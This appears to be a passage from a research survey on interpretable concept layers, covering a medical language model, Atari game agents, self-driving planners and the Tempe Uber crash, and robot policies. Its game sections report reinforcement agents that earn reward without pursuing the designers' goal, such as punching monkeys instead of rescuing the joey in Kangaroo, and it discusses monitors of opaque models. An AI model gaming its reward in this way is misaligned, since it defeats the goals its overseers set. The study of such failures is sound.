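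For each case, the researchers compared detected and missed hazards of the same kind, excluding that case, and picked the 20 concepts whose values differed most. Unlike Guide Labs, they overwrote the values in the concept layer itself. They tried several values between 0 and 1, as well as values typical of detected hazards. As a control, they edited random concepts.

They also tested other methods on Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model that detected 65 of the 144 hazards. In one, they trained a sparse autoencoder on Qwen's internal states and raised the 20 features most associated with hazards. In another, they calculated the average difference between Qwen's internal states on detected and missed hazards, then added this "correction direction" at a single layer. The table shows how many missed hazards each method made the model detect, and how many detected hazards it made the model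 miss. The Steerling figures cover only the physician-written cases.

| Edit | Missed hazards fixed | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to high but typical values | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, autoencoder features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
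| Qwen, correction direction at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, correction direction at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Every edit to Steerling in the table lost more correct hazard detections than it gained, and editing hazard concepts worked no better than editing random ones. The correction direction helped Qwen on balance, but only at high strengths, and it still left at least three quarters of the missed hazards uncorrected. Basu and colleagues conclude that regulators should ask for evidence that interpretability tools help people correct errors, instead of assuming that they do.

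The Steerling study shows that these corrections didn't help, but it can't show how strongly the concepts control Steerling's answers on tasks it can do well, because the model could barely do this one. It raised an alarm for 35% of the hazardous cases and 30% of the harmless ones. Its answers were also very unstable. Setting random concepts to 0 should have changed almost nothing, since 99.92% of concept values were already below 0.01. Yet afterwards Steerling detected 31% of the hazards it had missed and 38% of those it had caught, so its first answer hardly predicted its second. Much of this change was probably chance, since the original answers involved random sampling.

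A layer that uses 32 of 33,732 concepts at a time would leave 99.9% of them inactive even if it worked perfectly, so the many values near zero are weak evidence for Basu and colleagues' view that concepts contribute very little. It is more worrying that the concepts they chose to edit had an average value of 0.053 when Steerling caught a hazard and 0.051 when it missed one. A doctor looking at those values would have had almost no sign that anything needed correcting.

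The researchers do not say which version of Steerling they used, and it may not have had the later training that taught the model to respond to steering. Someone would have to repeat the test on the current version, using a task the model can do and with sampling switched off.

The Qwen experiments suggest that internal states could also be used for a separate alarm, which wouldn't require anyone to correct the model from inside. A simple linear classifier that read these states ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98% of the time, and the researchers infer that the states encode many hazards that Qwen's answers don't mention. That gap is probably smaller than they estimate. One physician wrote 92% of the hazardous cases but only 27% of the harmless ones, so a classifier that only recognised that physician's cases would already score 83%. When its answers are read less strictly, Qwen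 also detects 73% of the hazards rather than 45%. Still, such a classifier might help a person decide when to check an answer.

### Thinking that happens before the concept layer

Even if all of Steerling's concept values were accurate, the concept layer's position would limit what we could learn from them. In the bird classifier, the readable formula computes the species from features such as black wings. In Steerling, all 32 transformer layers come before the concept layer, and only a weighted sum comes after it. The model can therefore interpret a question, recall facts, compare options and settle on a reply before any concept gets a value.

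Suppose a patient asks Steerling whether two medicines are safe to take together. The transformer layers may or may not retrieve the fact that the combination is dangerous, and they then determine whether the answer is a warning or a reassurance. The concept layer may show "drug interactions" in both cases, because both answers are about that topic. Most of Steerling's concepts describe topics, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. A reader would learn what the answer is about, but not why the model reassured the patient.

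The model's memory of earlier text also bypasses the concept layer. To save time, Steerling stores internal states from the blocks it has already written, and the transformer layers use them directly when processing the next block. A conclusion from an earlier sentence can therefore influence a later sentence without appearing as a concept.

The safety argument requires a system in which only perception is opaque. Steerling doesn't meet that requirement, because its opaque part can make the choice that its readable part then turns into words. Madsen and colleagues promise exact explanations only of particular outputs, and they say these don't make the whole model understandable.

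Moving the concept layer earlier wouldn't solve the problem by itself. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) added named concepts to an inner layer of an image network whose output goes to a language model. The reason was that only about 19% of the 65,536 features an ordinary sparse autoencoder found there scored above average for both interpretability and steerability. Adding the concepts made the features easier to interpret and to steer with. But the language model that reasons about the image comes after those concepts and is still opaque. The two-part design needs a readable program in the language model's place, and nobody knows how to write one that can answer any question.

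The best reply on Steerling's behalf is that a transformer can do only so much before it has to write something down. Information moves only upwards from layer to layer, even when it comes from the stored states of earlier text, so no chain of steps can be more than 32 layers long unless the model writes a token and reads it back. A long plan would have to come out in pieces, and because the concept layer provides a breakdown for every token, a reader could follow the concepts as well as the words. How far people can rely on such written reasoning is a separate question. The reply is weaker for short decisions, because 32 layers may well be enough to recall a drug interaction and decide whether to mention it.

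Concepts that describe what the model is doing, such as "reassuring the patient", would reveal more than topics do. Madsen and colleagues suggest that future training could reward a model for basing its decisions on the right concepts. The decision would still depend on the opaque layers, so the concepts would give people a warning rather than control. A hospital could use software to hold back any answer with high values for both "drug interactions" and "reassuring the patient" until a pharmacist has checked it. The hospital would first have to test both concepts on labelled conversations, including some in which the model wrongly reassures patients.

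## Building agents on named concepts in video games

An agent is a system that acts repeatedly, and each action affects the situation it faces next. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, and training makes those that lead to more reward more likely. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. In an ordinary deep agent, the policy is a neural network that maps the screen image directly to an action.

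An agent needs a richer concept layer than a bird classifier. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the ball can be in the same place on two screens but be moving up in one and down in the other. An agent whose concepts include only positions has to act the same way in both cases. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, use an existing theorem to limit how much such confusion can cost:

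V*(s) − V_c(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

V*(s) is the expected total reward from situation s under the best possible policy, and V_c(s) is the same for a policy that is given only the concepts. The largest confusion, ε, is the most that the value of an action can differ between two situations with the same concept values. The discount γ, a number just below 1, sets how much future reward counts. If γ is 0.99, the limit is 20,000 times ε. Actual losses are usually far smaller, but the formula shows how slight confusions can add up over many steps.

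Wrong concept values do more damage in an agent than in an image classifier, because an agent's mistakes affect its later steps. An agent that misreads the ball moves its paddle the wrong way and starts the next step from a worse position. If a concept is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of 100 correct readings in a row is 0.6%. Raman and colleagues found that concepts with 95% accuracy were good enough for a puzzle with keys and doors, but not for Pong or for choosing insulin doses for a simulated patient. They also prove that even nearly perfect concepts can make an agent confuse the two situations it most needs to tell apart, if the errors fall in the worst places.

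Finally, reward can teach the wrong goal, because an agent may find a way to score points without doing what the designers wanted.

### From objects to an action

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) introduces SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), which play Atari games, the most common test for reinforcement learning. A SCoBot first turns the screen into a list of objects, such as "ball" and "enemy paddle", with their current and previous positions, sizes and colours. Fixed formulas then compute relations such as distances, speeds and the point where a moving object will cross another's path. A decision tree uses the objects and relations to choose an action. In Skiing, for example, the tree steers right if the left flag is more than 15 pixels away in a given direction.

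Trees are hard to train by trial and error, so a small neural network with two layers of 64 units learns the game first. An algorithm called VIPER then trains a tree to imitate the network. The tree plays the game in the network's place, so people who read the tree are reading the actual policy.

The tree version depends more on the relations than the neural version does. Removing them made the neural version noticeably worse in only one of nine games, but the tree version got worse in six. A network can calculate a distance from two positions, while a tree that compares one number at a time with a threshold needs many branches just to approximate it.

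People can guide a SCoBot by deleting objects, relations or actions it shouldn't use, and by writing extra rewards in terms of its concepts. The table gives average scores with and without this guidance.

| Game | Human | Deep agent | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 8,503 | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 |
| Bowling | 161 | 102 | 107 | 137 |
| Boxing | 4.3 | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 |
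| Freeway | 29.6 | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| Kangaroo | 3,035 | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Pong | 14.6 | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Seaquest | 20,182 | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 |
| Skiing | −4,336 | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |
| Tennis | −8.3 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots are at least on par with deep agents in all nine games and slightly better in five: Asterix, Boxing, Kangaroo, Seaquest and Tennis. In Boxing this is true only of the unguided agent. In Seaquest, both kinds of agent are far below human level. The deep agents were also weak baselines in some games. The researchers used a newer version of the Atari software that randomly repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. On the older version, their deep agents scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix, but the researchers give no SCoBot scores for that version. The results show that a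 named concept layer need not make an agent worse under the same conditions, but they don't show that an agent with one matches the best deep agents.

### What the tree showed in Pong

In Pong, the player moves a paddle up and down to return the ball past a computer opponent. When the researchers traced an unguided SCoBot's decisions through its tree, they found that it positioned its paddle based on the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball.

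The opponent's paddle works as a guide to the ball's position because the game makes the opponent follow the ball with a slight delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be easier to track reliably.

To test this explanation, the researchers made the opponent invisible without changing how it played. Although the ball was still visible, both the SCoBot and the deep agents dropped to the level of random play. Nobody had known that deep agents had this weakness in Pong. Importance maps, also called saliency maps, couldn't show how the network used each object. They had only marked the ball and both paddles, which seemed a sensible way to play.

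The researchers then deleted the opponent from the SCoBot's list of objects. The guided agent could play with the opponent visible or hidden. In the normal game, it scored 17.5, compared with 17.2 for the unguided agent. It won by hitting steep shots that the opponent struggled to reach.

This is good evidence for the safety argument's claim that people can find and fix faults in a readable reasoner. The fault was that the policy relied on the wrong concept. It wasn't a reasoning shortcut, because "enemy paddle" did stand for the enemy's paddle. Anyone could have hidden the opponent from a deep agent too, but reading the tree gave the researchers a reason to try it.

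They found the problem by following individual decisions, which is easier than understanding a whole tree. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml et al., 2026) prints a complete SCoBot tree for Pong as an example of a policy too large to read. The tree has about 30 end points. One condition subtracts the ball's horizontal position from the paddle's height, which has no obvious meaning, and some conditions lead to the same action whether or not they are met.

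Agents show the same weakness in games other than Pong. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) tested agents on simpler versions of the games they had learned. Unlike people, the agents did much worse on these than on the originals, which suggests that they consistently rely on shortcuts.

### When the reward is wrong

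In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey captive. But punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points than rescuing the joey, so agents tend to stay there and punch. The deep agents and the unguided SCoBots scored fairly well without completing the level.

Here the policy did what the reward encouraged, so deleting a concept wouldn't have helped. The researchers instead added a reward for progress towards the joey, coded as a reward for moving left on some floors and right on others, plus a smaller one for moving up. With this reward, the guided SCoBot completed the level every time. The concept layer made the reward easy to write, but a person had to know the goal and more or less spell out the route.

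A readable reward can still have unexpected results. In Skiing, the game gives a large bonus for passing between pairs of flags, but only at the end of the run, so agents don't learn which moves earned it. An agent first rewarded for being close to both flags learned to stop between them. It skied down the slope only when its reward also included speed.

### Perception was almost perfect

SCoBots did not have to recognise objects in these tests because a tool called OCAtari read them almost perfectly from the game's memory. The tests therefore hardly covered the opaque half of the design. To imitate a real detector, Delfosse and colleagues hid 5% of the objects at random and shifted positions by a few pixels. Only the scores in Kangaroo changed noticeably. They ran this test only on the neural version of the agents, not on the trees. A tree may be more fragile, since an error of a few pixels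 can push a value across a threshold and change the action. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) later replaced the memory reader with a trained object detector.

A list of objects also doesn't describe some games well. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player has to find a way through a maze, and the distance to a ghost is of little use if a wall separates them. Delfosse and colleagues left such layouts for future work.

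An agent that has to recognise concepts itself needs labelled examples of them, and an earlier method used between 1 million and 15 million labels. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduced this to between 300 and 5,000 in five games. It alternates between training the concepts and training the policy, because a better policy reaches situations that an early one does not. It skips most of the nearly identical frames and selects frames for labelling where several concept networks disagree. The agents reached nearly the maximum reward in all five games, including Pong with 5,000 labels.

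Labels from GPT-4o, an older language model, worked less well. With them, agents earned 83% and 88% of the maximum reward in two simple grid games but less than 25% in the other three. In Pong, GPT-4o got 87% of the concept values wrong. *CDE* (2025) handles unreliable labels by using them only as a noisy training signal, so the policy does not depend directly on them. This makes the agent more robust, but a person can no longer trace an action to a concept value.

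A long list of concepts is also harder to check. Raman and colleagues therefore chose the concepts that best separate situations in which the same action has different consequences. They simulated a person correcting half of the chosen concepts at random. Agents with these concepts scored 87% more than the best alternative in the key-and-door puzzle, but only 4% more in Pong. Nobody could make such corrections while the agent plays a fast game, so changing its concepts or rules beforehand is more practical.

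In both of these projects, an engineer can read the concept values but not the reasoning of the neural network that uses them to choose an action. The engineer could see that the concept values included the position of the opponent's paddle, but not that the agent was following that paddle.

### Mixing rules with neural policies

Rules written for every small movement are often clumsy, so several newer agents combine rules with a neural policy. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, run the two side by side and mix their action probabilities:

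π = β · π_neural + (1 − β) · π_logic

The weight β lies between 0 and 1 and changes with the situation. Suppose the rules give "climb" a probability of 1 and the network gives "punch" a probability of 1. If β is 0.9, the agent punches 90% of the time.

On a scale where random play is 0 and human play is 100, BlendRL scored 474 in Kangaroo, compared with 150 for SCoBots. It scored 95 in Seaquest, where the best of the other agents reached 61. After the researchers removed the enemies, BlendRL could still earn points while a deep agent earned none, although BlendRL's results varied a lot.

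People can read the rules that set β and see when the opaque network takes control. In Kangaroo, the network takes over when a monkey or a thrown coconut is close, and the readable rules take over when nothing is around. In Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, the network gained more control during training as the agent reached parts of the game with more enemies. The researchers had deliberately left punching and shooting out of the game descriptions used to write the rules, so the network had to supply those skills, much as a side channel makes up for missing concepts. As a result, people can read how the agent behaves when it is safe, but not how it reacts to danger. *Boosting deep Reinforcement Learning using pretraining with Logical Options* (2026) uses a similar mixture, in which a learned gate divides control between a logic-based manager and a neural policy.

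Learning can also change what the words in the rules mean. BlendRL relied on fixed definitions of relations such as "left of". *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent learn them from reward, with a language model's definitions as hints. This is useful in Kangaroo, where "left of the ladder" only helps if the ladder is on the same floor. In a simplified version of the game, agents scored about 3,600 with learned definitions and 3,683 with an expert's, but at most 1,112 with the language model's definitions unchanged.

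Some of the learned meanings were wrong, however. "Left of the ladder" sometimes responded to a ladder on another floor. "On the ladder" was biased towards the top floor, probably because reaching it earned so much reward. Someone reading the rule "if on the ladder, go up" would not notice this bias. High scores also didn't guarantee that an agent was pursuing the right goal. In the full Seaquest game, BlendRL scored 4,706 points without ever rescuing all the divers. In Kangaroo, a GRAIL agent had the highest score but reached the joey only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 for BlendRL.

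Emunds and colleagues use rules to choose between skills carried out by neural networks, rather than between individual movements. In Seaquest, their agent surfaces if oxygen is low or it has collected all the divers. Otherwise, it fights if an enemy is close. If no enemy is close, it rescues a diver if one is available and fights if not. A decision takes three checks on average, compared with 23.56 for an earlier set of rules that chose each movement. A reader can easily see that low oxygen takes priority over a nearby enemy, and can object to that choice.

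But these counts leave out the neural networks that carry out the skills. People can read the rules that choose a skill and the reward used to train it, but they can't see how the skill works. In the version of the agent with fixed rules, the log would show that the submarine surfaced because oxygen was low, but not why it steered into a shark on the way up. Another version is more opaque because its rules only list the skills that make sense, and a network picks one. If oxygen is low while an enemy is close, that network picks whether to surface or fight.

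## Separating perception from planning in robots and vehicles

In the Atari tests, a tool read the objects almost perfectly from the game's memory. A car has to recognise objects itself, and a single mistake can kill someone. Engineers have nevertheless used the two-part design on a larger scale in driving than in any other field.

In a modular driving system, neural networks turn data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a class such as "pedestrian" or "vehicle". The next step predicts where each object will go, and a planner, which has traditionally been ordinary code, chooses a path that avoids them all. The object list is the concept layer. If people wrote the rules for prediction and planning, those two steps are the reasoner.

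### Modular and end-to-end driving

An end-to-end system replaces these steps with one network that turns sensor data directly into steering and braking. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of such systems. Tesla used to rely on hand-written code but scrapped it after finding human values hard to codify, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. In Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gives the example that a network can learn when to drive around a puddle. A coded planner can do this only if someone has defined puddles as a concept and written a rule for them.

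Waymo, the leading robotaxi company, uses an intermediate design. It started with many specialised models, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), also from Waymo, describes the replacement. One network combines the sensor data, and a second, which processes images and text, interprets rare scenes such as a burning car on the road. A third uses their outputs to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path.

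Waymo's networks exchange both named objects and unnamed embeddings. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) includes a diagram that shows the sensor network producing both. Training can also adjust all the networks together. In the terms used for image models, Waymo has a concept layer with a large side channel and joint training. An engineer can therefore read the object list but can't assume that the proposed path depended on it.

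The named objects are also used to check a path before the car follows it. A separate layer tests the path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can reject it. This could give people an inspectable check on an opaque planner. But Waymo describes this layer as "AI-based" too, and doesn't say how much of it consists of fixed rules or whether it has its own perception. If it relies on the same object list as the planner, it will also miss any pedestrian the list omits.

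Waymo says purely end-to-end systems couldn't meet its safety standard. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants others to adopt also favour Waymo, because it has a head start. Tsui reports that across 170 million miles, Waymo's cars had between 82% and 92% fewer crashes than average human drivers in three categories, such as crashes that cause injuries. These figures cover the whole car, including its sensors, maps and learned planner, so they don't show how much the readable parts contribute.

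Developers of end-to-end systems also provide outputs that people can inspect. Teslarati reports that Tesla can reconstruct a three-dimensional scene in milliseconds to help engineers interpret and test its network. EMMA, a research model from Waymo, produces a path, a list of objects and a road layout from the same camera images. Such reconstructions, object lists and road layouts can reveal perception errors, but the path need not depend on them. Motional, another developer, has worked with MIT on a "Concept-Wrapper Network" meant to make opaque driving networks easier to interpret.

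Nvidia combines the two approaches. In its design, a classical system and a reasoning network each propose a path, and an arbitration layer picks one, according to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a report on an industry summit. The network can explain its choices in words. As with the game agent that mixed rules with a neural policy, how inspectable the whole system is depends largely on whether people can read how the arbitration layer chooses.

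### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. Software was driving the car, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

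| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
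| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car first detected the woman from about 107 metres away, while travelling at 44 mph. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and each time her classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been. It generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, and it treated anything classified as "other" as stationary. As she walked steadily towards the car's lane, the software therefore repeatedly treated her as a new object that was either standing still or moving along the next lane.

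Classifying her correctly might still not have saved her. By default, the software did not predict that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a person's movements, and only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and stopping in time would have required braking harder than the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared. In such emergencies the software suppressed braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it didn't warn the operator when that second began. When the second ended, braking within the limit still couldn't prevent a collision, so the software sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually. It would not brake hard just to soften an impact.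 The operator had spent about five of the last six seconds looking down towards her phone. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Another problem with the braking rules was that Uber limited how fast the braking force could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the suppression began. Braking immediately under that limit would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

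Because the log contained named classes and predicted paths, investigators could see that the sensors had detected the woman in time and could identify the rules that delayed the car's response. Uber could then change those rules, and the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says that the new software keeps an object's history when its class changes and no longer suppresses braking. Uber ran a later version on the sensor data from the crash and reported that it recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds, and began braking more than 4 seconds, before the original impact. That version included other changes and also classified her correctly, so the test doesn't show that the new rules alone would have saved her.

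People at Uber could have read all of this before the crash. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks and were trained for it. Yet Uber kept a rule that ignored such crossings. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor. The safety argument depends on people being able to notice and correct a bad rule, but a company also has to assign someone to look for one.

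Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's own. Volvo, which made the car, simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with that system on, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. A simple independent system might have protected her better than a readable log.

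### Verifying a planner under assumed perception errors

Engineers could have tested Uber's rules in advance against an object whose class keeps changing. A more systematic method is to prove that a planner is safe as long as perception errors stay within a stated limit. Engineers cannot prove directly that the perception module is correct, because nobody can specify in pixels what every pedestrian looks like. Instead, they replace the module in the proof with the set of all outputs it might give for a given real situation, then show that the planner acts safely on every one.

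Suppose a car is travelling at 45 mph, or 20.1 metres per second, and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. Its planner brakes fully once the reported distance to a person in its path falls to some threshold. Engineers assume that the perception module reports everyone in the path from at least 60 metres away. They also assume that its distances are at most 10% too long and at most half a second old. In half a second the car covers 10.1 metres, and it then needs v²/2a to stop, where v is its speed and a its braking:

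10.1 + 20.1² / (2 × 7) = 10.1 + 28.9 = 39.0 metres

The reported distance may be 10% too long, so the threshold has to be at least 1.1 × 39.0, or 43 metres. A planner with a threshold of 40 metres would fail the check. When the module reports 40 metres, the person may have been only 36.4 metres away half a second earlier. In that case, the car would hit her at about 6 metres per second.

Such a proof also has to describe the car accurately. If deceleration builds up at only 5 metres per second cubed, as in Uber's car, the stopping distance rises from 28.9 to 42.4 metres and the threshold to 58 metres. The assumptions about perception matter even more. In Tempe, the software took 4.4 seconds from first detecting the woman to predicting that she was in the car's path. The car would have covered nearly 90 metres in that time and needed another 42 to stop, but it had only 107 metres, so a planner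 proved safe for a half-second delay would still have hit her.

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) starts from the safety requirement and calculates how large the perception errors can be without violating it. In simulations of a small electric car, a network estimated the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane, and a short formula turned these into a steering angle. The researchers divided the possible positions and angles into small regions. For each region, they measured the network's typical error, then calculated how far an estimate's error could differ from it before the steering took the car further off course. An automatic program checker confirmed that the steering code met the requirement for every estimate within these limits.

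They then counted how often the real network stayed within the limits. With the finest division, it did so more than 90% of the time in several regions, but much less often in others. Near the lane centre, for example, the limits shrank almost to nothing, because a car that is already on course can hardly improve. The researchers consider failures there less serious. Even where the network stays within the limits 90% of the time, the proof doesn't cover the other 10%. They warn against reading such figures as the probability that the car is safe, because real roads may differ from the test images.

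The same idea works for classes. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2022) discusses a picture of a person walking a bicycle, much like the woman in Tempe. A classifier might give "cyclist" a probability of 0.55, "pedestrian" 0.40 and "car" 0.05. It can give the planner both "cyclist" and "pedestrian", which together have a probability of 0.95, instead of only "cyclist". If the planner chooses an action that is safe for both, the action will be safe at least 95% of the time.

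This guarantee requires calibrated probabilities, which concept models often lack. Failing one time in 20 is also far too often near pedestrians. A higher target means passing more classes to the planner, which makes the car more cautious, and sometimes no action is safe for all of them. Safety also depends on the planner's rules for each class. Adding "pedestrian" to the set would have helped little in Tempe if those rules didn't account for pedestrians crossing there.

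### Monitoring whether the assumptions hold

A car on the road can't measure its perception errors directly, because it has no true distances and classes to compare its estimates against. It has to rely on signs of error, such as an object that keeps changing class or sensors that disagree. A monitor that responded to changing classes could have reacted in Tempe between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact. At 2.7 seconds, the car was still about 50 metres from the woman and needed about 42 metres to stop. But the same monitor would sometimes make the car brake for shadows or plastic bags, and Uber had introduced the suppression to avoid such false alarms.

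*Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) tested a monitor that describes the camera image and the lidar data separately, using relations such as "in front of", and looks for contradictions between the two descriptions. In one simulated scene, an attacker shifted a van in the lidar data while keeping it in line with the van in the camera image, a change that ordinary checks miss. The van's relation to a nearby truck then differed between the two descriptions, so the monitor could flag the attack. This was an early feasibility study of deliberate attacks, and it doesn't show how often the monitor would catch ordinary mistakes or raise false alarms.

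*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes combining these methods. Each perception module would come with a contract stating the conditions it needs, such as good sensor data, and the accuracy to expect under them. If a monitor detected a violation, a simpler, verified controller would take over from the learned one. The module could also report "unknown" instead of guessing. Uber's software already had a similar output, the class "other", but its rules treated unknown objects as stationary. Such an output helps only if the planner responds to it cautiously. The paper is a research agenda and does not present a working version of the full system.

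### Robots with checkable plans

*Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI*, a proposal led by Bosch researchers, describes how a factory robot could use named facts to plan how to fasten a screw. The robot's perception module fills a belief state, a list of facts with a source and a confidence for each. For example, a vision-language model might identify the screw's thread as M3 with a confidence of 0.70, while the factory's design files list the hole as M3 and the material as aluminium.

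A symbolic planner then checks that the screw fits the hole, finds that the screw needs a Phillips screwdriver, and looks up the maximum torque, 0.6 newton metres. It plans five steps: pick up the screw, align it, insert it, tighten it and verify the torque. Software checks every step before the robot moves. During tightening, the robot also stops if the torque rises too quickly, which can mean that the screw has gone in crooked. If this keeps happening, the system can propose a lower torque limit, such as 0.55 newton metres, for an expert to approve.

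The researchers use the task as an illustration and report no experiments. Their guarantee covers only the plan, and it holds only if the belief state is correct. Five of the facts the guarantee relies on come from the vision-language model, with confidences between 0.70 and 0.93. If these were calibrated and independent, the chance that all five facts are correct would be about 43%. The researchers say the planner can withhold low-confidence facts, but they don't give a threshold. A high threshold would often stop the robot, while a low one would let it carry out a formally correct plan with the wrong screw.

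### Policies that encode an instruction without following it

A checked plan also helps only if the robot carries it out. Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (October 2026), Jiang, Cao and colleagues tested whether such models follow their instructions. They kept each scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object that the robot could see and reach. They tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two models that also learn to predict video, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. The table shows which object the robot went for.

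| Setting | Policy | Object now requested | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

The policies had learned which object usually goes with a scene. Given an unrelated sentence instead of the instruction, FastWAM still completed the original task in 87% of these simulated scenes. It succeeded every time with the correct instruction, so an ordinary test would have suggested that it followed instructions perfectly.

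The networks did encode the new instruction, however. Simple linear classifiers could identify the newly requested object from the networks' internal states with high accuracy, and changing the instruction altered their intermediate predictions of the movement. But the words contributed little to the final action compared with the image, and the networks' attention could stay on the original object.

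This weakens any safety check that reads concepts from inside an opaque policy. A monitor could correctly report that the network has registered "red cup" while the arm reaches for a knife. It also affects robots that plan with a symbolic planner but move using a neural policy. The log may show that the plan specified one screw while the arm picks up another, so the robot should check which screw it is holding before tightening it.

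## Keeping the reasoning of general-purpose agents readable

A robot that fastens screws needs only a short list of concepts, and engineers can write its rules in advance. A general-purpose agent might answer email, repair a program and plan a trip on the same day, so nobody can list everything it will have to recognise or decide. Most such agents use one language model for both recognition and decisions. Several proposals would move part of the decision into code or statements that people can read, though each still relies partly on an opaque network.

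### Plain code written by language models

The most direct proposal, constructability, is to have a language model write the agent as ordinary code that people review before the agent runs. Its proponents, who put it forward in 2024, would start with a simple program and add every skill or repair as a pull request, a proposed change that reviewers can read, test and reject. If the agent had acquired a dangerous skill, reviewers could delete it before release. They can't review the training of a neural network this way, because each step slightly changes all of the weights and nobody can read what the changes mean.

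The proponents' main evidence that plain code can be good enough is Stockfish, a chess engine that was far better than any human before it used any deep learning. Its developers test proposed changes automatically. In the period the proponents examined, it gained more than 700 Elo rating points, enough to score about 98% against the earlier version, while its code stayed about the same length. But chess has fixed rules, and a program can read the board without a perception module. Stockfish's later history also weakens the argument. In 2020 the developers made the engine stronger by adding a neural network that evaluates positions, and they later removed the hand-written evaluation code. Stockfish now combines an opaque evaluation of positions with a readable search through possible moves.

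The proponents also tried their method on photographs, which nobody has managed to recognise well with hand-written code. Claude, a language model, planned how visible parts combine into objects, such as a window, a body and wheels into a car. For one kind of flower, the proponents trained one tiny network to recognise petals and another to recognise the central disc, then combined them into a flower-head detector that was right 85% of the time. The complete flower detector was right on 76% of images, compared with 92% for an ordinary small network. Half the images showed the flower, so guessing would get 50%. The readable detector therefore gained 26 points over guessing, while the ordinary network gained 42, which is a large difference for a yes-or-no question about one flower. The petal and disc networks are still opaque, although each is small and does one job.

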